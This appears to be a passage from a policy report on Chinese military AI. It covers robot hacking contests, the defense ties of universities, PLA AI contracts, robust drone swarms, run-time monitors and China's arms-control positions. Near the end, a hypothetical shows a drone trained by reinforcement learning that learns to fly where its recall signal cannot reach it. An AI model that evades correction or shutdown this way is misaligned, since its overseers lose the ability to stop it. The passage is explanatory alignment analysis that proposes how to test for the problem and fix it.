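China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in 2017. NUDT won against 21 other teams, three of them from abroad. Cary writes that one of the foreign teams had been a finalist in the American contest, but the evidence is thin, since the team competed under a different name and Cary identifies its probable leader from a professor's CV. According to one of Cary's sources, another team had copied code that an American contestant had published.

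The contests' first organizers were mostly civilian, but they included an intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. Its 13th Bureau and the Ministry of Education were responsible for the first three contests. The bureau handles cybersecurity for government agencies, and some of its regional offices also take part in hacking operations, so its interest could have been defensive, offensive or both. Its role is clearer evidence that a security ministry supported security research than anything in the grant programs, but it concerns software flaws, not attacks on AI models.

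The PLA then became more involved in these contests. In 2019 its Information Engineering University helped oversee one for college students. The university belonged to the branch of the Strategic Support Force that ran military hacking, and Cary suggests it may have been looking for recruits. In 2021 a laboratory that Cary places under the CMC's Equipment Development Department ran another contest, the Zongheng Cup, in which each team had two people and one automated system.

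The laboratory's place in the PLA is less certain than Cary's main text suggests. An endnote explains that three scientists listed both the laboratory and the Beijing Institute of System Engineering as employers in 2015, when the institute belonged to the department's predecessor. Cary assumes that the reforms did not move it. But the 2017 reforms moved research institutes from other parts of the PLA to AMS, so the laboratory may now belong to a different part of the military.

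By September 2021 China had held at least seven of these contests, while DARPA had not repeated its own. Prizes were about $50,000, compared with $250,000 in some private contests. Cary argues that political pressure made up for the small prizes, because a university or company able to work on a Party priority could hardly refuse.

Cary writes in another endnote that none of the systems in the American or Chinese contests used machine learning. They followed reasoning procedures that people had written in advance, so whether they count as AI depends on the definition. Since Cary wrote, language models have become able to find and exploit software flaws, so the skills NUDT showed in 2017 may now matter less than its experience building automated systems and testing them against opponents.

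No public evidence shows that the PLA has used a system from these contests. Cary thinks state hackers would be ready to adopt one, and points to a case in which, according to MIT Technology Review, the Chinese government took a hacking technique from a different contest and used it to spy on people in Xinjiang. That case shows the government watches such events for useful tools. But a technique that people had devised for breaking into iPhones is easier to put to immediate use than a machine that can hack on its own.

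## How do civilian universities take part?

Most Chinese universities outside the PLA answer to the Ministry of Education, another civilian ministry or a local government, but many also do some work for the armed forces. The table lists seven kinds of tie, starting with the one that commits a university most deeply.

| Tie | What it involves | What it reveals about one research group |
|---|---|---|
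| Defense key laboratory | A permanent laboratory for military research on campus | A lot if the group belongs to it, little otherwise |
| Membership of the Seven Sons | A long-standing mission to serve the defense industry | Little, because it covers the whole university |
| Co-administration by SASTIND | An agreement that gives the defense agency a role in a civilian university | Very little |
| Military-civil fusion laboratory | A center meant to turn civilian research to military use | A lot about its own staff |
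| PLA contract | A product or study that the military has ordered | A lot about the team that does the work |
| Single grant | Research on a topic that a defense body supports | Something, if the grant paid for the work in question |
| Co-author from the PLA | At least one joint paper | Only that these people worked together |

The ordering applies to whole universities, so it can be misleading about a single research group. A computer vision professor at one of the Seven Sons may do no military work, and someone at a former teachers' college may be writing navigation software for the PLA.

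### Defense key laboratories

*China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a directory from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, dates the network of defense key laboratories to 1991. It profiles 98 laboratories, up from 56 in the previous edition, which started from a list that had circulated online. Most of the 42 additions are obscure. Universities tend to publish more about their laboratories than state companies do, and the PLA publishes least. The laboratories still missing are therefore more likely to be military or corporate, and the directory probably overstates the importance of universities.

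Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, use a wider definition of a defense laboratory. They include three other types:

- Defense core discipline laboratories each specialize in one defense technology, and most are at the Seven Sons.
- "Type B" key laboratories belong to the Ministry of Education. They do mainly defense research, although no military body supervises them.
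- Some state key laboratories answer to SASTIND even though their official names leave out "national defense".

The last type is an exception, since a "State Key Laboratory" is normally civilian. English names are even less helpful. Stoff and colleagues identified 45 defense laboratories that had published with American co-authors, and only two used "defense" in any version of their English name. China has also begun to merge its civilian and defense laboratories into a single national network, which may make the names even less informative.

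Most defense key laboratories study subjects far from AI security, such as engines, explosives, materials and radar. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI database of China's National Defense Industrial Base* lists the laboratories with their aliases and hosts. Three of those with a university host work on recognizing targets or on intelligent machines:

- **Multispectral image processing.** Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, hosts this laboratory in its School of Artificial Intelligence and Automation. Multispectral images combine several bands, such as visible light and infrared, which could make printed patterns less effective.
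- **Underwater robots.** Harbin Engineering University hosts this one in its College of Shipbuilding Engineering. The full Chinese name begins with "military" (军用) and includes "national defense". One English version, "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Autonomous Underwater Vehicle", omits both.
- **Precision guidance and automatic target recognition.** NUDT is the main host, but the database also lists Shenzhen University, a civilian institution. The subject is the same as in NUDT's study of fake radar reflectors.

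The laboratory for information system security is at AMS, with no civilian university listed. Two other laboratories, both run by CETC institutes, have "Information Security Control" in their English names but work on electronic warfare. Their Chinese names in the database describe their subjects as communications countermeasures and electro-optical countermeasures, which means jamming or blinding an enemy's equipment. An English search for "information security" would therefore include them by mistake.

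The database is a working list that marks some hosts as "likely" or "possible" and still refers to the defunct Strategic Support Force. It is good evidence of laboratories' names and locations, but not of whether anyone there studies attacks on AI models. A target recognition laboratory has an obvious reason to study them, but it could instead be working on better lenses and faster chips.

### The Seven Sons and Beihang

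The Seven Sons of National Defense are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees all seven. They teach ordinary students and publish ordinary science, but they also train engineers for weapons companies and develop military products.

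Beihang has strong defense ties and a robustness group, but no obvious connection between them. The database lists it as hosting at least five defense key laboratories: aircraft engines, aircraft control, computational fluid dynamics, inertial navigation, and reliability engineering. It shares the aircraft control laboratory with an institute of AVIC, the state aircraft maker. The reliability laboratory seems to focus on physical equipment rather than AI, since its full name pairs reliability with "environmental engineering", the study of how equipment stands up to conditions such as heat and vibration.

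Xianglong Liu's group works on adversarial examples and physical attacks. Its papers usually list another Beihang laboratory, the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, which is not one of those five. That laboratory's name contains no reference to defense, but Stoff and colleagues found exceptions, so the name alone can't establish whether the laboratory has ties to defense.

The group has published both attacks and defenses. The traffic-sign test in Liu's slides was the group's own work. In 2021 it also published a camouflage pattern for cars. The AMS scientists who later covered a whole car compared their pattern with the group's. Anyone can test a published method, so the comparison is not evidence of cooperation, but it does show that military scientists can use a university's research without paying for it or knowing the researchers.

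### SASTIND's other universities

Beyond the Seven Sons, SASTIND co-administers at least 58 civilian universities, according to Stoff and colleagues, who say they prioritize combining civilian and defense research. These universities usually stay under their existing ministry or province, and an agreement with SASTIND helps them build up the departments that matter to the defense industry. Because such an agreement can cover fields as different as medicine, law and shipbuilding, it is poor evidence of what a university's computer scientists do.

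### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts?

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

These records only partly support the common view that private firms now lead Chinese military AI. Companies that report no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 organizations and won 764 contracts, more than either state companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 organizations with the most awards were long-standing partners of the PLA: seven state-owned defense companies, three of the Seven Sons, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with more than 40 institutes that bid for these contracts.

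The money also favors the state companies:

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State companies received about 63% of the reported contract value. The figures for research institutions are the least complete, because 36% of their contracts list no value, compared with just over 20% for the other two groups.

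The list of 15 depends partly on how subsidiaries are counted. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one. So the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears as a single winner of 92 contracts, although its Institute of Automation, which works on computer vision, won only five. If each institute were counted separately, fewer of the long-established organizations would make the list. The totals by value would hardly change, so they are better evidence that state companies still lead.

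The notices with a stated value add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. They do not include classified contracts.

Universities won a modest share of the contracts. The Seven Sons won 114, an average of 16 each, and Northwestern Polytechnical University alone won 33. One of these paid almost $700,000 for the design and testing of "a certain model algorithm", a title that gives almost no detail about the work. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of unmanned underwater vehicles reassigns its tasks. The topic fits the work of the university's defense laboratory, but the contract may have gone to a different team.

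Universities outside this group also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and Tsinghua and Beijing Jiaotong University won seven each. East China Normal University, which began as a teachers' college, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

The average PLA contract with a research institution was worth about 1.1 million yuan, less than half of a typical joint-fund grant. A professor with a grant can follow an interesting result and publish it, but a contract requires the professor to deliver what the PLA specified.

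Some of the contracts are closer to robustness research than any of the PLA requests for proposals that CSET described in its later study. Beijing Jiaotong University agreed to develop a module that analyzes uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, and an environment for verifying it. McFaul and colleagues think this was probably for assessing how robust certain systems are. A system that estimates its own uncertainty could hand a decision back to a person when that uncertainty is high. But it could still miss an adversarial example, which can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The contract's title does not mention attackers.

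### Tsinghua's two kinds of work

The military AI laboratories that Tsinghua has announced are easy to confuse with its adversarial machine learning group, which is one of the best known in China.

In 2017 Tsinghua University announced plans for a military-civil fusion laboratory for advanced defense technology (军民融合国防尖端技术实验室). The following year You Zheng, then a Tsinghua vice president, wrote that the CMC's Science and Technology Commission had entrusted the university with building a high-end laboratory for military intelligence, meaning military uses of AI. Because these statements come from the university, they are strong evidence that its leaders wanted to work with the military and that a military funder had approached them. They are weaker evidence of what either laboratory went on to do, because an announcement does not give the staff, budget or results. The two names may also refer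 to one project at different stages.

Tsinghua's machine-learning group that studies robustness is in the computer science department. It produced Yinpeng Dong's thesis and other work on attacks and defenses. None of the three Tsinghua papers whose funding lines appear earlier credits a military-civil fusion laboratory. Their one possible link to a defense company is a joint-fund grant whose partner they don't name. Members of the group could have advised the military laboratory or moved to it without their papers showing it, but being at the same university is not evidence that they did.

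One of Tsinghua's PLA contracts has a title that McFaul and colleagues translate as "a Certain Type of AI Adversarial Virtual Target Generation Software for UAVs". They suggest that the software may help to stress-test the systems that drones use to find targets. Its purpose is unclear because *duikang* (对抗), the word translated as "adversarial", appears in the Chinese term for an adversarial example but also means combat or confrontation. The software might create images that fool a drone's target recognizer, or supply simulated enemies for the drone to fight in training. In the published title, the letters "XX" replace a word just before "AI" that might have shown which meaning was intended.

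On the narrower reading, this would be the clearest known case of the PLA buying adversarial testing from a leading civilian university, but on the broader reading, the PLA bought a simulator. The award went to Tsinghua as a whole, and the title does not identify the department that did the work. It may have been the machine-learning group, but aerospace engineers and automation researchers also build drone software.

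Tsinghua has also signed cooperation agreements with two state companies that make missiles and spacecraft. The evidence shows that the university works with the defense sector, but it is unknown whether its robustness group takes part in that work.

### Universities linked to hacking groups

The universities' ties to the intelligence services have more to do with people than with research money. Security researchers call a hacking group that works for a state an "advanced persistent threat", or APT. The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* summarizes Dakota Cary's 2021 CSET study of six universities with links to such groups.

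The links vary a great deal in strength:

- Hainan University employed a professor who took part in operations with APT40. An anonymous research group, Intrusion Truth, attributes APT40 to a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security.
- A professor at Southeast University and a contractor for the same ministry held a hacking contest in 2014 that awarded points for breaking into real targets in the United States. Malware from the contest also turned up in the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem.
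- Staff at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote papers with members of APT1, a PLA unit, and its hackers used university email addresses to register equipment for attacks.
- Xidian University ran a joint graduate program with the branch of the Ministry of State Security that managed APT3. The program reportedly paired students with the ministry's own employees.
- Zhejiang University and Harbin Institute of Technology served as recruiting grounds, but Cary did not tie either university directly to an attack.

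Treating the six universities as one category hides differences in how deliberate their involvement is. A university that shares a graduate program with an intelligence service has chosen to do so, while another's graduates may become military hackers simply because it has a good computer science department.

Most of the AI research that Cary found at these universities used machine learning to protect ordinary computers, for example by spotting malicious web addresses or unusual network traffic. Some of it could help attackers, including work on guessing passwords at Shanghai Jiao Tong and on finding and exploiting software flaws at Xidian. The Southeast professor who organized the contest had moved on to detecting unusual network behavior, with money from three secretive programs for information security research. Only Zhejiang's research seemed to concentrate on attacks against AI models.

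Published papers may not show all of Harbin Institute of Technology's research on AI and cybersecurity. Of the 51 machine-learning papers Cary found there, 49 were about medicine and only two about cybersecurity. The university is cleared for top-secret projects, and Cary argued that it was probably doing research on AI and cybersecurity that it could not publish. Government reports and descriptions of its laboratories also support this conclusion.

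Cary's main conclusion was that close relations let state hackers quickly put laboratory research to use. The human links make this believable, but the article includes no example of an attack that used AI research from one of these universities. Such a case would be hard to find. Staffan Truvé, of the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that an attack by a learned algorithm would look nearly the same as one by ordinary software.

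### Zhejiang University

Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, does some of the strongest civilian research in this field. Wenyuan Xu's laboratory specializes in attacks on sensors. In 2017 it showed that ultrasound, which people can't hear, could carry spoken commands to a phone's voice assistant. A team that included Shouling Ji built DEEPSEC, a platform that tests 16 kinds of attack on image classifiers against 13 defenses. Researchers at the university have also studied poisoned training data and backdoors, according to The Record.

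Ultrasound attacks alter what a microphone picks up before the software processes it. An army might take an interest because the same idea applies to the gyroscopes and cameras on a drone. But it applies equally to cars, phones and medical devices, so a civilian laboratory doesn't need a military reason to study it.

Zhejiang University's documented ties to the military and security services are through recruitment and joint authorship. Many Chinese military hackers came from the university, and its students can take courses on intelligence work, which Cary thought would be of little use to anyone outside national security. Donghua Wang, the first author of the AMS car camouflage study, has listed both Zhejiang and AMS as employers. Wang may have been an AMS scientist studying for a degree at Zhejiang, or a Zhejiang student working at AMS.

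The camouflage paper therefore links Zhejiang directly to military research on attacks against AI, and this link is stronger than recruitment. However, it involves one researcher, and none of this evidence involves Xu's laboratory or DEEPSEC. A list of universities that publish with the PLA would include Zhejiang because of papers like this one, and a reader could easily conclude from the list that the university's security laboratories work for the military.

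### What a tie proves

Some critics regard Chinese universities as parts of one military research system. Stoff and colleagues make this argument most fully about defense laboratories. They argue that these laboratories exist to meet military needs, so foreign partners must assume that the laboratories will look for military uses of everything they study, even renewable energy. They add that the distinction between designated defense laboratories and others is largely semantic, because many laboratories without the label run classified programs or work with the PLA.

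Chinese officials have sometimes encouraged this view. In 2017 the Party secretary of Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that universities should be on the front line of military-civil fusion.

If many laboratories without the defense label do military research, the label's absence is no reassurance, and searching for the label is not a good way to find such research. Stoff and colleagues ran into this problem with the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, which they treat as a defense laboratory while conceding that no current authoritative source describes it as one. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's database lists a defense laboratory with a different name at the same university's powder metallurgy institute. Stoff and colleagues' better evidence is that members of the team had led defense research programs, some of them classified.

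Others argue that a label on a university is weak evidence about a given laboratory. Stoff and colleagues accept part of this, writing that institutions differ widely in their ability and mandate to support defense programs. Contract data also support the argument. McFaul and colleagues checked the contract winners against an Australian guide that rates Chinese universities by risk. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts, 29 had a high or very high rating, 14 had a medium or low one, and eight were not in the guide. So 43% of these military suppliers did not have a high or very high rating. The ratings cover much more than AI contracts, so this is not a fair test of the guide, but it shows how much a rating of a whole university can miss.

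The two sides are often answering different questions, one about the university as a whole and the other about a particular research group. Suppose 10% of a university's research groups work for the military. If an official has to approve partnerships with 20 of its groups, chosen at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one works for the military. The official has good reason to be cautious about the university, but someone who claims that a randomly chosen group works for the military will be wrong nine times out of ten. A critic who makes that claim about a robustness laboratory at Tsinghua, Zhejiang or Beihang needs evidence about the laboratory itself, such as a contract that names its department or a professor's CV that lists a post in a defense laboratory.

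## What do Chinese defense researchers mean by trustworthy and controllable autonomy?

China's official aim is for military AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The phrase appears in the arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in English in November 2025. Three years earlier, in a working paper for United Nations talks, China (2022) wanted weapons to be "secure, reliable, manageable". Both versions probably translate the same three words, 安全、可靠、可控, so the new English wording is not evidence of a new policy. "Trustworthy" translates a fourth word, 可信. Apart from *anquan* (安全), discussed earlier, the words have fairly settled engineering meanings:

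| Chinese | Usual English | What an engineer normally means |
|---|---|---|
| 可靠 (*kekao*) | Reliable | It works as specified, for a stated time and under stated conditions |
| 可信 (*kexin*) | Trustworthy, credible or trusted | People have good grounds to believe a result or rely on a system |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | Controllable or manageable | An operator can bring the system into the state they want |

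*Kexin* is the easiest of these terms to misread. In "trusted computing" it refers to hardware that checks whether anyone has altered the software. The Equipment Development Department's 2018 call for research, posted by Northwest University (2018), includes a topic on the *kexin* of simulations, meaning how far their results can be believed. A paper on "trustworthy" drones may therefore have nothing to do with how the drones make decisions.

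The 2018 call doesn't offer a general definition of trustworthy autonomy for drones, but its targets show what the funder wanted to measure:

| Topic | Target |
|---|---|
| Reliability of drone swarms | Measures that cover more than 90% of the relevant reliability, maintenance and support factors |
| Flying in tight formation | At least 15 drones, with control methods that meet "robustness requirements" |
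| Swarm networking | More than 64 members; the network must reorganize itself within a minute |
| Launch and recovery from the air | At least 40 drones launched and 20 recovered within 20 minutes, with more than 95% recovered successfully |

The four performance targets measure whether a swarm keeps its formation, stays connected and returns. None of them measures whether the drones pick the right target or stop when told to. "Robustness" in the formation topic seems to mean coping with air disturbed by neighboring drones, not with an attacker.

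### Learned policies and captured teammates

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses an action from what the vehicle observes. Ordinary training looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward. To prepare for an enemy, a developer can instead look for the policy π that does best after an attacker has done their worst:

max over π of [ min over a of E[R(π, a)] ].

R is the reward for the whole mission, and a is the attack, which is limited to actions such as jamming one radio link or taking over one drone. This is adversarial training again, with the signs reversed because the developer wants a high reward instead of a low error.

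As with image classifiers, robust training can make a team of drones perform worse when none of them is compromised. Suppose one policy relies on close teamwork and succeeds in 95% of ordinary missions, but in only 30% of missions where the enemy controls one of the drones. A more cautious policy succeeds in 88% and 70%, respectively. The cautious policy has the better average only if the enemy captures a drone in more than about 15% of missions. Worst-case training would favor the cautious policy even if captures were much rarer, so the developer has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up.

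One topic in the 2018 call was fast decision-making by drones in combat. The funder suggested using game theory, which deals with opponents who respond to each other's moves. The winners had to model three combat environments and predict the enemy's intentions in real time. This topic comes closer to worst-case training than the recognition topics described earlier, which set average accuracy targets. But the funder set no minimum success rate against an enemy who controls a member of the team.

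The networking topic includes jam-resistant signals and data security, which protect a swarm against outsiders. But a captured drone may still hold valid encryption keys, and in that case the other drones will accept its messages as genuine.

### A swarm with one false position

Seven drones fly in formation along a road and need to agree on where the center of the group is. Six correctly report that they are 96, 98, 99, 101, 102 and 104 meters along the road, an average of 100. The enemy has captured the seventh, which reports 800. The ordinary average of all seven is 1,400 ÷ 7 = 200 meters, so one false report moves the estimated center by 100 meters.

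A simple robust rule, the trimmed mean, has each drone sort the reports, throw away the highest and the lowest, and average the rest. It discards 800 and 96, leaving

(98 + 99 + 101 + 102 + 104) ÷ 5 = 100.8.

If the captured drone reports a very low number instead, the result is 99.2. The drone can move the estimate by at most 0.8 meters, whatever it reports.

If up to f drones may send false reports, each drone discards the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. If a remaining false report were higher than every genuine one, the f reports discarded above it would also be false, for a total of f + 1, one more than the assumed maximum. The same reasoning applies at the low end, so the average falls within the range of the genuine reports.

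The rule fails if there are more false reports than it discards from each end. If the drone at 104 is also captured and both captured drones report 800, discarding one report from each end gives an estimate of 240 meters, while discarding two gives 100.7.

A captured drone can also send its teammates different values. One teammate may receive 800 meters and calculate 100.8, while another receives −800 and calculates 99.2. Their results differ by only 1.6 meters, and further rounds bring them closer together. If every drone can communicate directly with every other, this works only when fewer than a third of the swarm has been captured. A fully connected swarm of 64 could therefore tolerate 21 captured drones. Real swarms tolerate fewer because distance and terrain limit which drones can communicate.

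Small errors can also add up. Suppose the drones have lost satellite navigation and hold their formation around the center they have just calculated. The captured drone always reports a position slightly ahead of everyone else, which is less suspicious than reporting 800 but has the same effect. Each round moves the whole formation forward by 0.8 meters. At one round per second, the swarm drifts 48 meters a minute, even though every drone follows the rule correctly. The swarm needs an outside reference, such as a landmark, to detect the drift.

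Another of the 2018 topics covers this kind of relative positioning in swarms of at least ten drones with limited radio range and bandwidth. The funder wanted positioning accurate enough for swarm flight but did not ask for resistance to false reports from a drone in the swarm.

The rule also discards some correct information. If only one drone has seen an obstacle, its unusual report looks much like a false one. Trimming suits quantities that all the drones should roughly agree on, but it is a poor way to handle a warning from a single drone.

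### Monitors that hand over control

Nobody can check in advance everything a large neural network might do. Engineers can instead let the network fly a drone while a much simpler program, called a run-time monitor, checks for a few dangerous conditions. If one occurs, the monitor hands control to a basic controller that can only do simple things like slow down, hover or return to base. The monitor and the basic controller are small enough to test thoroughly.

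Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. To stop in time it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before braking starts and b is the braking rate. At 20 meters per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 meters per second squared, it needs 10 + 40 = 50 meters. The monitor therefore takes over when the boundary is 50 meters away. At 30 meters per second it has to take over at 105 meters. It never needs to know why the neural network was heading for the boundary.

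The monitor needs an accurate position for the drone. If it is set to act 50 meters before a boundary, and a false navigation signal makes the boundary seem 60 meters farther away than it is, the drone will already be 10 meters past the boundary when the monitor acts. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network can also fail at the same moment. The basic controller needs a safe action to take. A ground robot can usually stop where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, and a drone that hovers under fire is an easy target.

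A boundary is easy to write down as a rule, but "don't fire on civilians" is hard because the monitor would have to recognize civilians to enforce it, and that is the kind of task that required a neural network in the first place.

The closest topic in the 2018 call is a system that predicts failures in complex software while it is running, with at least 80% accuracy. If that means the predictor is right 80% of the time for both healthy and failing software, and one check in 1,000 comes just before a failure, then 1,000 checks would produce an average of 0.8 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. A drone that handed over control at each warning would do so about once every five checks, too often to fly its mission. The call does not explain how the military would use the predictions, which may have been intended for maintenance.

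The uncertainty module that the PLA ordered from Beijing Jiaotong University could also trigger a handover, though the contract's title doesn't confirm that use.

### One operator and many vehicles

One person can supervise several drones if each needs attention only occasionally. If each drone requests a decision every five minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, an operator working without a break can handle 300 ÷ 20 = 15 drones. If combat makes the requests three times as frequent, the limit drops to five. If all 15 drones send requests at once, the last one waits 280 seconds before the operator looks at its request. The designers have to decide what a drone does while it waits, and that choice may matter more than whether a person is formally in charge.

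The operator must also know when to trust the machine. Researchers can ask operators how much they trust it, but they learn more by comparing how often operators accept its recommendations with how often those recommendations are right. Suppose a target recognizer is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog, and an operator who can't tell good recommendations from bad accepts 90% in both. In fog, 30 of every 100 recommendations will be wrong and the operator will accept 27 of them, so having a human in the loop will stop only three of the mistakes.

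The Equipment Development Department had noticed that people and machines often fail together, and its 2018 call includes a topic on faults in human-machine interaction. The winners had to build a mathematical model that covered human fatigue and error, mechanical failure and wear, and environmental shocks. The model also had to account for the order of events, since a tired operator may respond to a sensor fault with a worse mistake, where a rested one would catch the fault. Its results had to be within 10% of a simulation's.

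The topic's three required elements do not include trust. A rested operator who makes no slips can still rely too much on a recognition system that has worked well all week. The topic treats the operator mainly as a component that can fail. That view is natural for reliability engineers, but it leaves out much of what a commander would mean by trust.

### Testing and certification

It takes a great many physical tests to show that a system is very reliable. To be 95% confident that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. After only 20 perfect flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. These figures hold only if the test flights resemble real ones, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out.

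A recovery target that sounds strict for one drone may be too loose for a swarm. If each drone in a swarm of 20 has a 95% chance of being recovered safely, and failures are independent, all 20 will be recovered in only about 36% of missions.

Engineers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and must then show that the simulation is accurate. A swarm could pass a million simulated tests and still crash on its first real flight if the simulation modeled the wind incorrectly. The 2018 topic on *kexin* addressed this problem. The funder offered to support four projects on judging the credibility of simulations whose parts change and get reused.

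China's national military standards (GJB) already cover many ordinary tests. One topic in the call, on a transparent material that blocks electromagnetic radiation, refers applicants to GJB 150, the standard for testing resistance to conditions such as heat, damp and vibration. The swarm topic cites no such standard, and its winners were to develop their own measures of reliability and show how to check them through analysis, simulation and physical trials. So in 2018 the department was still paying for a way to measure a swarm's reliability. That fits military authors' complaints about missing test standards, although the PLA may have adopted some since.

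Certification is even harder for machines that keep learning, because their software changes after it is certified. Yet the 2018 topic on combat behavior called for "adaptive learning and evolution" (自适应学习与进化). In 2022, China's diplomats listed "evolution" among the traits they consider unacceptable in an autonomous weapon.

### What China tells other governments

China has argued for rules on military AI since at least 2021. That year its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper in Geneva and urged the great powers to show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post. He presented it at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers.

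The 2022 working paper contains China's most exact proposal. China gave five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon must have all five listed characteristics to be unacceptable. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, China took this position at the 2022 talks and considered highly autonomous weapons acceptable as long as they were always under human control.

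Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls this a remarkably narrow ban. A swarm that chose its own targets but had a working recall signal would not be covered. Mako thinks the proposal is more consistent with having a person supervise weapons and be able to interrupt them than with requiring a person to approve every strike. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed several Chinese delegates. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow, because they expected fast technical progress to make such weapons possible soon. Even if they are right, any military could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

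China has also been cautious about binding law. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United Nations that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", once countries agreed on what to regulate. The following month, according to Mako, 156 countries voted for a resolution urging faster work on such an agreement. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

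The State Council Information Office released the white paper on November 27, 2025, as AI Safety in China reported. The official English text calls for people to bear final responsibility and for weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Chinese is slightly stronger. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* quotes it as 始终处在人类控制之下, "under human control at all times", but the official translation leaves out "at all times". The white paper also mentions but doesn't explain a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. In its *Working paper* (2025), dated the same day, the Chinese government wanted to balance humanitarian concerns with "legitimate military security needs".

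Ambassador Shen Jian repeated the "at all times" wording at the United Nations in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

In November 2026, after Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower understanding, covering major strikes and decisions, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement could mean very little in practice, because an operator who can't see the situation clearly would still count as "involved".

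On November 21, the members of the weapons convention ended a week of talks in Geneva. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention decides by consensus, and Russia led the opposition to a stronger text. China was among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. That seems more favorable than China's abstention a year earlier, but Russia's objections meant China did not have to show what it would accept.

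### Obedient, predictable or stoppable?

"Controllable" can mean that a weapon follows its commanders' orders, that they can predict what it will do, or that they can stop it. A weapon may have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, a drone that carries out every order may still behave unexpectedly in fog, and a land mine is highly predictable, but nobody can stop it from detonating if a child steps on it.

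The white paper gives priority to obedience, since it states that the purpose of human control is to prevent unauthorized actions. One would expect this from an army under Party command, although any army wants its weapons to obey. The 2022 list covers both stopping a system and predicting its behavior, because its traits include having no way to end the operation and learning that exceeds human expectations. The 2018 research targets mostly concern the narrower problem of predicting whether the hardware, software and network will keep working.

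The international draft text on autonomous weapons has also prompted a dispute over predictability. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the convention's expert group was still negotiating that December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft's standard for them is "context appropriate human judgment and control". An earlier version had required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the removal of this requirement. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that users need a working understanding of a weapon to have meaningful control over it.

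AI alignment researchers also want systems that people can stop and correct, but they worry that training can reward a system for avoiding being stopped. A better radio or off switch won't solve that problem. Suppose a drone in training earns 10 points for reaching its target and nothing if its commander calls it back, which happens on 20% of flights. On the open route, it earns 8 points on average. A second route runs behind a ridge that blocks the radio, and the drone loses 1 point for the extra fuel. The recall can't reach it there, so it earns 9 points. Reinforcement learning will favor the ridge route, although nobody told the drone to ignore its commander and it has no concept of disobedience.

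The off switch in this example works whenever the signal gets through, so the drone would pass a test of the switch and might also pass a test of whether it obeys the orders it receives. To find the problem, testers would have to compare the routes the drone chooses when it can be recalled and when it can't. The developers could then fix the problem by rewarding the drone for staying in contact, or by giving it full credit when it obeys a recall.

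Defense engineers and alignment researchers both want to be able to interrupt an autonomous system, but the 2018 topics described here concern failures of parts, people and software rather than incentives that a reward function creates by accident. A run-time monitor could help with both problems by forcing a drone to turn back whenever it loses contact, whatever action the learned policy selects. The two fields also differ over whose wishes count. A drone that attacks a village on its commander's orders is controllable in the military sense, and making it more reliable would not change those orders.

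### Does reliability make these weapons easier to use?

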